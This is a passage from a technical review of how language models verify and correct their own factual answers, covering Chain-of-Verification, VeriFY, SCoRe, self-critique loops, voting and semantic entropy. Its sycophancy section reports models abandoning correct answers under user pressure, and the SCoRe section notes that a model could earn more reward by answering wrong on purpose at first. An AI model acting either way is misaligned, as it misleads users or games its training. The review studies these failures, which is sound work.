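| Wikipedia lists, factored (per question) | 0.55 → 0.52 (−5%) | 4.05 → 1.52 (−62%) |
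| Biographies, factor+revise (per biography) | 9.3 → 8.8 (−5%) | 7.3 → 3.5 (−52%) |
| MultiSpanQA, factored (per 100 expected items) | 38 → 46 (+21%) | 57 → 46 (−19%) |

On the Wikidata questions, which asked for lists of people such as Boston politicians, the method removed most of the wrong names but also more than a third of the right ones. The final answers averaged about one name per question, and nearly two-thirds of those names were still wrong.

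The 70% accuracy on verification questions roughly accounts for this loss. If the model gets the birthplace of a correctly listed politician wrong, it will probably drop the name. With a 30% error rate, it would therefore lose about 30% of the right names, close to the 36% it did lose. Wrong names are easier to remove, because the model only has to give a birthplace other than the city in the question, even if that birthplace is incorrect.

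The biographies improved considerably. The average number of facts in each fell from 16.6 to 12.3, and multiplying these averages by FActScore suggests that false facts halved while true ones fell by only about 5%. These figures are approximate because FActScore is an average over biographies. The explicit comparison seems to have helped keep true facts, since the factored version without it kept only about 7.5 per biography. Shortening alone can't explain the higher score. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2's biographies to ten sentences, their FActScore rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

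MultiSpanQA is the only test with clear evidence of correction. Recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46, so the final answers must have included correct items that the drafts lacked. The number of items hardly changed, which suggests that the model often replaced a wrong item with a correct one.

The difference may come from whether a verification answer supplies a correction. If a draft gives the wrong year for the printing press, a question about the year can produce the right one for the model to copy. In a list of politicians from New York, an open question about each name can show which ones to delete, but learning that Clinton was born in Chicago doesn't produce another name to replace hers. Factor+revise relies even more on deletion, because it rebuilds the text from claims that have passed the check.

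Some of the paper's figures for the Wikipedia lists are inconsistent. Dhuliawala and colleagues report 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong names per question for the two-step version, which implies a precision of about 0.49, but they give it as 0.21. The counts for the factored version imply a precision of 0.25 rather than the reported 0.22. The fall in wrong names may therefore be smaller than it looks.

### Tests on newer models

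Llama 65B came out in early 2023 and is far weaker than current models. Later tests of the method have been much less encouraging.

In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested factor+revise on two versions of Llama 3.1. They used four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers and scored the results with VeriScore, which checks claims against Google search results. Unlike FActScore, VeriScore also measures recall, so an answer needs a certain number of supported claims for full marks (43 for biographies).

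With the 70-billion-parameter model, the method lowered the score on three of the four sets by between 0.5 and 2.5 points and raised it on the fourth, biographies, from 37.1 to 37.7. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered all four scores, most sharply from 63.1 to 44.1. Chen and colleagues found that the revised answers were often shorter, with high precision but much lower recall. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, rated the larger model's revised answers above its ordinary ones only 31–39% of the time.

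This doesn't really contradict the 2023 results. Both papers describe a method that makes answers shorter and more precise, but only VeriScore penalizes missing facts. The prompts also asked for as many specific details as possible, which made the penalty for deletion especially large. The revised answers could still be better for a reader who prefers a few reliable facts to many doubtful ones. But if the method had mostly replaced false claims with true ones, it should have done well on both measures.

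*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from tests of several correction methods on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the models, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, but lowered it by 1.4 points on common-sense questions. On GPQA's difficult science questions, it raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4%. The starting score is below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's usual four options, so the revision may have fixed badly formatted answers as well as wrong ones.

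Tie and colleagues also measured repaired and spoiled answers separately, which few studies do. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA, the method repaired 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At these rates, it raises accuracy only if fewer than about 89% of the initial answers are right. Claude's initial accuracy on HotpotQA was 88.3%, so the method would have raised it by only about 0.2 points, despite the high repair rate. The rates may also overstate how well models correct themselves, because the test drew on answers from different models, and a strong model can repair a weaker one's mistakes by knowing more. HotpotQA also exists in versions that supply Wikipedia passages, so the test may not have relied on memory alone.

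In the most recent test, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*) ran Chain-of-Verification on chemistry questions with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, without tools. They asked the models for molecular formulas, the formation energies of compounds (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups, which classify the symmetry of crystals.

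| Type of fact | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The percentages cover only replies with an answer the scoring software could read, so even the small improvements could be partly due to the model withholding answers. The formation-energy figures are also corrected for a minus sign that the software misread. For these results, the method needed four model calls per answer instead of one.

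Polat and colleagues conclude that a model can't supply a reference value it lacks, and their other results support this. Errors in molecular formulas rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for the most recent ones. When software checked the models' formulas against a chemical database and gave them the right value after each detected mistake, the models readily used it, and errors fell from 22% to 4%.

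Chemical formulas are a hard case for the method, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and rephrasing the question gives the model few new associations to draw on. The averages also combine very different models. Before any checking, GPT-5.5 got only 1% of its formulas wrong, compared with 46% for Qwen3-235B, so the strongest model had almost no errors to correct. The result therefore doesn't rule out gains on Wikipedia facts that strong models have stored but sometimes fail to recall.

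Many extensions of the method supplement the model's memory with outside information. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines the method with document search, because a model relying on its own knowledge may confirm a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also added search to the verification step. With the 70B model, this raised all four scores by 0.2 to 3.1 points over those of the unchecked answers.

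### VeriFY: training a model to check and abstain

Chain-of-Verification relies on prompts and does not change the model's weights. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to carry out a similar check themselves. Their method, VeriFY, is meant to make a model abstain when its answers disagree.

The first step was to make training examples from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The model to be trained answered a question, and a larger model wrote a verification question about the same fact. The first model answered the verification question without seeing its earlier answer. It then answered the original question again with the verification question and answer in view. A judge model decided whether the two answers to the original question agreed. If they did, the example ended with the first answer, and if they didn't, it ended with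 a refusal.

In one example, the question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Dwight D. Eisenhower. The verification question is which leader held office in the year the strip first appeared, and the model answers that Harry S. Truman was president in 1950. It then answers the original question again with Truman, detects the disagreement, and responds that it doesn't have enough knowledge to answer.

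Truman is the right answer, so the model has corrected its error, but the training example teaches it to abstain. Altinisik and colleagues kept only examples in which the model's check agreed with a right first answer or disagreed with a wrong one. Abstaining after a disagreement is cautious, since the disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. Whether the model should have said "Truman" depends on how often such second answers are right.

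Models learn to write the text they are trained on, so an example containing "Eisenhower" could strengthen the error it is supposed to expose. Altinisik and colleagues dealt with this by masking the false statement, which means that it stays in the model's input but training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. In the *Peanuts* example, the model learns to write the verification question, the answer "Truman", the judgment and the refusal, but not the first answer.

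The researchers compared two forms of masking. Minimal masking skips only the false stages. Span masking skips everything up to and including the last false stage, so if the second answer is also wrong, the model learns only from the judgment and the refusal. Both forms did better overall than training on the full examples.

Altinisik and colleagues tested eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows results for four of them on TriviaQA, before and after training with span masking, as percentages of all questions.

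| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 → 74.7 | 22.0 → 10.0 | 0.9 → 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 → 75.8 | 14.8 → 9.7 | 5.3 → 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 → 61.1 | 32.2 → 10.5 | 0.8 → 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1 → 51.7 | 42.8 → 10.4 | 0.1 → 37.9 |

In the abstract, Altinisik and colleagues say that VeriFY reduces hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% and recall by 0.4–5.7%. Those ranges don't match their TriviaQA results, where, with span masking, wrong answers fell by 34–76% across the eight models and accuracy fell by 1.1–6.0 percentage points.

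Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but its wrong answers fell by 12 points, which is worthwhile if avoiding wrong answers is important. A simpler method, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, reduced Gemma's wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced its right answers to 64.3%.

The totals include some new right answers. After training, Gemma 2 9B declined to answer some questions it had previously got right, which made up 4.5% of all questions. Without new right answers, it would have scored at most 72.5%, but it scored 74.7%, so it newly answered at least 2.2% of the questions correctly. The check probably did not produce these answers, because VeriFY teaches a model either to keep its first answer or to abstain. It is more likely that training changed some of the first answers.

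VeriFY reduces right answers more on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, which wasn't part of its training, Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell from 46.7% to 25.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 37.0% to 30.8%. That is a drop of about a sixth, compared with 3% on TriviaQA.

The training examples also have to come from a model closely related to the one being trained. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples made by Gemma 2 9B, it abstained on only 0.3% of questions, compared with 28.3% after training on its own examples. They suggest that the examples don't transfer because model families represent uncertainty differently.

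## Asking a model to reconsider its answer

The simplest way to make a model check itself is to ask it to find problems with its answer and then ask it for a better one. A user or script does this in one conversation, so the model's input includes both its first answer and its criticism when it answers again. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, this method doesn't hide the draft from the checker or split it into separate claims.

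*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with GPT-3.5. In the first, a host invites 16 people, a quarter of whom won't come, and so needs 0.75 gift bags per invitation, at $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. When told to find problems with its answer, it explained the mistake confusingly but reached the right total, $24. In the second example, it correctly calculated that a month's supply of yogurt would cost $75. After the same instruction, it said it had made a calculation mistake and gave a wrong answer.

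Madaan and colleagues introduced an early form of this loop, Self-Refine, in 2023. A model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it, and can repeat the last two steps. Madaan and colleagues reported gains on several tasks but almost none in mathematics.

Some of the gains came from weak first prompts. In one task, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but this requirement was clear only at the feedback stage. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53% to 61%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the model included 82% of the concepts in its first answer, and revision lowered the figure to 75%.

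### Accuracy before and after a second look

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues had models criticize and revise their answers for up to two rounds, without any hint about whether an answer was right. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday matters from CommonSenseQA, and questions from HotpotQA, which the models answered from memory. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, and the other models answered 200 questions from each. The HotpotQA test had only 100 questions.

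| Model | Test | First answer (% right) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
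| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

After two rounds, accuracy was lower in every row. But this is limited evidence about remembered facts, because only HotpotQA tests them directly, and GPT-4 answered just six fewer questions correctly there.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of revision, a drop too large to be chance. By the revision formula, the model must have changed at least 49.7% of its right answers to wrong ones (1 − 0.381/0.758). That minimum assumes it corrected none of its wrong answers, and any corrections would raise it. If the model corrected 20% of its wrong answers, for example, it must have changed 56% of its right ones to wrong.

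Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking a model to criticise its answer can push it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

An instruction to find problems also implies that there are some. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, the researchers used a neutral prompt, which said that the model's answer could be correct or incorrect. They also tried two other wordings. None of the three improved either model's accuracy. With the gentlest, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point on each test after two rounds, or one question in 200. Llama 2 lost at least 20 points on both tests with every prompt.

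### Gains that came from knowing the answer

Earlier studies had reported large improvements from the same kind of loop. Kim and colleagues (2023), for instance, found gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Their software compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

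When Huang and colleagues used this stopping rule, they got similar gains. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA. Without the rule, both scores fell.

The first version of the paper shows that the model itself may contribute little to such gains. Huang and colleagues kept the stopping rule but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. After one wrong answer to a CommonSenseQA question, four options are left, so two guesses will find the right one half the time, and four guesses would give any model a score of 100%. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as self-correction raised it. GPT-4 would score 91% with two rounds of guessing, compared with the 85.5% it reached by revising its own answers.

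### What makes a comparison fair

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the conflicting studies and concluded that many had not made clear what they were testing. Researchers need different experiments to test whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether its final answer is better than another method would give.

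To show that a model can improve unaided, researchers have to write the first prompt as carefully as the revision prompt, use the same model for both, and keep the correct answer out of the process. Self-Refine doesn't meet the first condition because, for some tasks, its first prompt included instructions or worked examples that didn't fit the task, while its revision prompt had suitable ones.

If the revision stage uses outside information, the first answer should use it too, where possible. A system that searches the web only to check its draft could have searched before writing it, so comparing the two versions exaggerates the value of checking. A code interpreter is an exception because it has nothing to run until the model has written a program. To test whether revision beats other methods, researchers can start with a weak first answer, but they should compare revision with methods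 that use a similar amount of computation, such as a majority vote among several independent answers.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model improved its answers to general tasks through prompted self-criticism alone. They make exceptions for tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. One is the number puzzle Game of 24, where anyone can confirm a solution by doing the arithmetic. Another is Chain-of-Verification's lists, where a model can check each name separately, although much of the improvement on those lists came from deleting names.

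Self-correction worked more widely when models received reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running their code, or had special training, which often required more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the weak point is criticizing the answer, since models can usually revise it well once they have a reliable account of what is wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues also say in their checklist that researchers should try strong prompts before reporting that self-correction fails. They note that most studies had used simple ones.

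### Checking an answer by working backwards

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* that prompting a model to correct its answers can work if it has a better way to check them. Their method, ProCo, hides an important part of the question and has the model recover it from the proposed answer.

In one of their examples, the question is who plays Skylar in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*, and the model answers Paris Berelc. It then picks out "Skylar" as the key condition and replaces it with X. The model is then asked what X is, supposing that the answer to the new question is Paris Berelc, and it replies "Skylar Storm". A further prompt asks whether this could be the same as "Skylar". If so, the model keeps its answer.

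If the check fails, the software adds the answer to a list of likely wrong answers and asks the original question again, with a note that the correct answer is probably not on the list. The process ends when an answer passes the check, the model gives the same answer twice in a row, or three rounds are complete.

The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 without outside documents, as percentages of answers that were right. The first four tests are factual.

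| Test | First answer | Simple criticism | Chain-of-Verification | ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.4 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | 69.2 | 71.3 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| WebQuestions | 38.2 | 39.2 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.9 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 75.5 |

These are corrections rather than deletions, because each question calls for one answer. They also fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often recall a fact better in one direction than in the other. Even the simple criticism loop helped slightly on three of the four factual tests. Its large loss was on CommonSenseQA, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so their negative result may apply less strongly to factual questions than their paper's title suggests.

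The factual scores count only answers that exactly match a reference answer, so revision could raise them just by changing the wording. Partial-credit scores rose by similar amounts on most of these tests, but they also depend on wording.

Some of ProCo's other figures raise doubts. On GSM8K, Wu and colleagues report that it changed right answers to wrong ones 2.5% of the time and wrong answers to right ones 8.2% of the time. If these are shares of all questions, accuracy would rise from 78.6% to 84.3%, but the paper reports 87.1%. The GPT-4 scores for first answers and simple criticism exactly match Huang and colleagues' on all three tests, even though Wu and colleagues name a later version of the model. ProCo's apparent rise from 49% to 61% on HotpotQA may therefore be a comparison of two different models.

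### Training a model to revise

Another reply to the negative results is that ordinary training never teaches models to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method for teaching them to do so, and tests it on mathematics with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. The training software uses the correct answers to assign rewards, but during testing the model has to decide without them whether its first attempt needs changing.

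They first tried simpler training methods. One, called STaR, trained the model on cases where it had corrected its own wrong answer. After this training, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones. When they added examples in which both attempts were right, the model learned to change very little. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition math problems, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

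| Training | First attempt (% right) | Second attempt (% right) | Share of right answers spoiled | Share of wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30% | 10% |
| STaR, repairs only | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35% | 12% |
| STaR, repairs and right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4% | 6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2% | 15% |

Standard reinforcement learning has a similar problem. A model can earn a high reward by improving its first answer, but it can earn just as much by learning to solve the training problems at the first attempt and then repeating its answer. Kumar and colleagues found that models quickly drifted towards repeating their first answers.

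SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those it made before this training. Since the first attempts stay about as faulty as before, the model can't earn more reward by perfecting and repeating them, so it has to learn to make useful changes.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress, equal to α × (second score − first score), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Repeating an answer therefore earns no bonus. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1.

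A model could earn more of this reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model discourages this, and on MATH the first attempts became more accurate. On programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

Both stages contributed to the gain from revision on MATH, which was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. The paper's headline figure of 15.6% is the difference between the full method's 4.4-point gain and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss.

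Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. At the untrained model's rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones, revision would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 24% of first answers were right. At SCoRe's rates, that threshold is about 86%.

Kumar and colleagues did not test SCoRe on factual questions. A model trained with it might also learn to leave correct factual answers alone. Its ability to fix wrong answers is less likely to carry over, because many of those fixes probably depend on redoing a calculation.

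### The same mistake from someone else

Models are much better at correcting a mistake in a user's message than in their own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting identical errors in both places. In the simplest example, the error is answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model corrects this to 2 when the user says it, but if the test inserts it at the start of the model's own reply, the model may end the reply without correcting it.

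Tsui defines the blind spot as the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of coming from the user. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% of the time when it appeared in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

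Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because people who write example answers rarely include mistakes and corrections. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets he examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however", compared with 30 and 170 in two collections of text from reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples shrank its blind spot by 76%. Models built for reasoning showed little or no blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a mathematical explanation of the same effect.

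These results are less encouraging for factual answers. The inserted errors were in simple tasks, mathematics and logic, where the models could usually work out the right answer. Tsui also collected factual errors that two small models had made and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 4 of 76, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 14 of 130. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, or they may have had it and failed to use it.

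The main experiment also differs from a request to reconsider because the model continues its own reply without being asked to check anything. Every item contains an error, so the test can't show how many right answers the model would change to wrong ones after "Wait".

### "Are you sure?"

Users often challenge an answer without giving a reason. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) responded to models' answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?" The models changed some answers and became less accurate, according to Tran's summary in *Not One Belief* (2026). Such tests are harder to interpret because a challenge can act as social pressure as well as evidence, as *Who Flips?* (2026) notes about the phrase "I think you're wrong".

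*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how often two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones when challenged. The challenges included bare doubt, appeals to authority and emotional appeals. The Qwen model changed 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones. For Llama, the figures were 43.1% and 14.0%. At these rates, challenging the models raises accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of their first answers are right.

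Tran tested small and mid-sized open models on short factual questions and separated the effect of the user's attitude from that of any answer the user suggested. Asking again or agreeing with the model fixed almost no errors. Saying "I think that's wrong" made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to the correct answer when they were wrong. Models changed their answers much more readily when the user named a specific alternative, whether or not it was correct.

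Tran then looked at 81 TriviaQA errors that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again. The model corrected two of them after further requests in the same conversation and none in a new conversation. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model accepted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording. Because Tran selected errors the model had already repeated, the results understate how many errors a first request might correct. In follow-up tests, four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, also corrected few errors when nobody supplied an answer.

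The result was different when the model was allowed to abstain. It declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times, but also 62% of those it had got right both times.

Stronger models differ widely in how they respond to a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on moral and arithmetic questions. They compared each challenge with a copy of the conversation that left out the user's objection, because models sometimes change an answer when merely asked again. Nine of the models ran without visible reasoning.

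On the moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to mild doubt (22 points) than to the opposite opinion (13 points). Neither made much difference to Claude Opus 5. Across ten of the models, the effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions a model had answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly than on those it had always answered the same way.

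The moral questions have no agreed right answers, so changing a verdict neither fixes an error nor introduces one. When pressed on the arithmetic problems, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any new working.

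## Comparing several independent answers

When a user asks the same question in several new conversations, neither the earlier answers nor the user's doubts can influence the replies. How often the replies agree is a clue to whether the model knows the answer. If a model names the same award winner in all ten replies, it may well have learned the name. If it gives five different names for a prize with one winner, at least four of them are wrong.

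A set of repeated answers can serve to pick the best answer or to decide whether to trust the model at all.

### Majority voting

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model work through a question several times and returns the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with one attempt to 74.4% with 40.

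The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. With enough attempts, the right answer will nearly always get the most votes.

Voting makes a model return its most likely answer more often, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote among 15 attempts is right only 21% of the time. With more attempts, the vote's accuracy approaches zero. If the model instead gives the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, a vote among 15 attempts raises accuracy from 60% to 79%.

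*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this problem in small models on hard science questions. On most questions, a vote among 64 attempts was less likely to be right than a single attempt. The overall score could still rise if the gains on the remaining questions were large enough. Neither the agreement among a few early attempts nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which questions voting would help.

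Voting also helps less as models improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that when a model solves 98% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt, there is almost nothing left to correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) adds that reasoning makes a model's errors less frequent but more alike. Going from one attempt to eight appeared to help about three times as much without reasoning as with it.

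Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to help either. The same paper tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weights rarely changed the winning answer, and when they did, the new answer was right only 56.3% of the time.

### Voting on remembered facts

Zhao and colleagues tested majority voting on closed-book questions from SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, using five reasoning models and up to 15 attempts per question. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most on SimpleQA, about 4 points with 15 times the computation. GPT-5 mini gained about one point on SimpleQA, all of it from the first five attempts, and nothing on FACTS Parametric.

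Wrong answers did become less common for every model. They fell by about 5 percentage points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller open model. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong with one attempt but not with a vote among 15. In these cases, the vote produced either the right answer or an abstention, and the table shows how often it produced the right answer.

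| Model | SimpleQA (% right) | FACTS Parametric (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| o3-mini | 20.4 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 0.6 |

The voting itself may explain many of the abstentions, because "I don't know" can win even when a model guesses most of the time. If the model guesses ten different dates and says "I don't know" five times, "I don't know" wins with five votes because each date gets only one.

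The corrections in the table also overstate the benefit, because they don't count the right answers that the vote lost. On FACTS Parametric, 14.5% of the errors that GPT-5 mini avoided became right answers, yet its accuracy didn't rise, so the vote must have lost about as many right answers as it gained.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, since right answers replaced two-thirds of the errors it avoided on FACTS Parametric. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may store more of the facts, or that a Google model may have an advantage on questions that resemble web searches.

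### SelfCheckGPT

Voting works for short answers, but two biographies of the same person will almost never match word for word. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul, Liusie and Gales in 2023, compares long answers one sentence at a time. They tested it on biographies written by GPT-3.

The model first writes the passage to be checked, then writes several more from the same prompt. For each sentence in the first passage, the software estimates how well each of the other passages agrees with it, and averages these estimates to give the sentence a score. In one version, a second model makes the estimates by classifying whether each passage contradicts the sentence.

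Suppose a biography says its subject is a computer scientist who finished a doctorate in 2002. If ten further drafts all mention computer science but give six different years for the doctorate, SelfCheckGPT will flag the year but not the profession. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, it never asks the model about the year directly. It also doesn't replace the year, so a user still has to delete the sentence or look up the date.

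The method needs nothing but the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose activations and probabilities are hidden.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a single number that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. It treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, so "Michio Sugeno" and "The winner was Professor Sugeno" don't count as a disagreement.

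*HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the formula. If the answers fall into *M* groups, and *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where the sum runs over all *M* groups. Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award ten times. If nine answers name Sugeno and one names someone else, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

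*H* = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

If the model instead gives five names twice each, every share is 0.2, and

*H* = −5 × (0.2 × ln 0.2) = ln 5 = 1.609

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.303. Dividing by that maximum puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where the 9-to-1 split scores 0.14 and the five-way split scores 0.70. A developer can then set a threshold above which the system abstains. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer for the 9-to-1 split and abstain for the five-way split.

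The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. If nine of the ten answers had named the same wrong person and one had named Sugeno, the entropy would still be 0.325, and a majority vote would return the wrong name. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), a model gives the same wrong answer five times, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks completely reliable.

### Errors that stay the same

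*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a medical example. Two versions of Llama 3 8B choose a treatment from a list for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. Both make a mistake. When the researchers shuffle the options, the basic version keeps changing its answer, which would warn a user who asked more than once. The version trained to follow instructions chooses tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin does not.

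An error is stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and unstable if its answers vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods detect each kind. They had four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error stable only if all 15 meant the same as the original.

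The table shows each method's average AUROC over the four models on TriviaQA. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| P(True), the model's own judgment of its answer | 0.84 | 0.72 |
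| Probe on the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Same probe combined with one on another model | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy detected unstable errors very well, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 across all the models and both sets of questions. It was almost bound to fail on stable errors, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of disagreement. Its score on them even fell below 0.5, probably because some right answers varied a little and so looked more suspicious than the stable errors.

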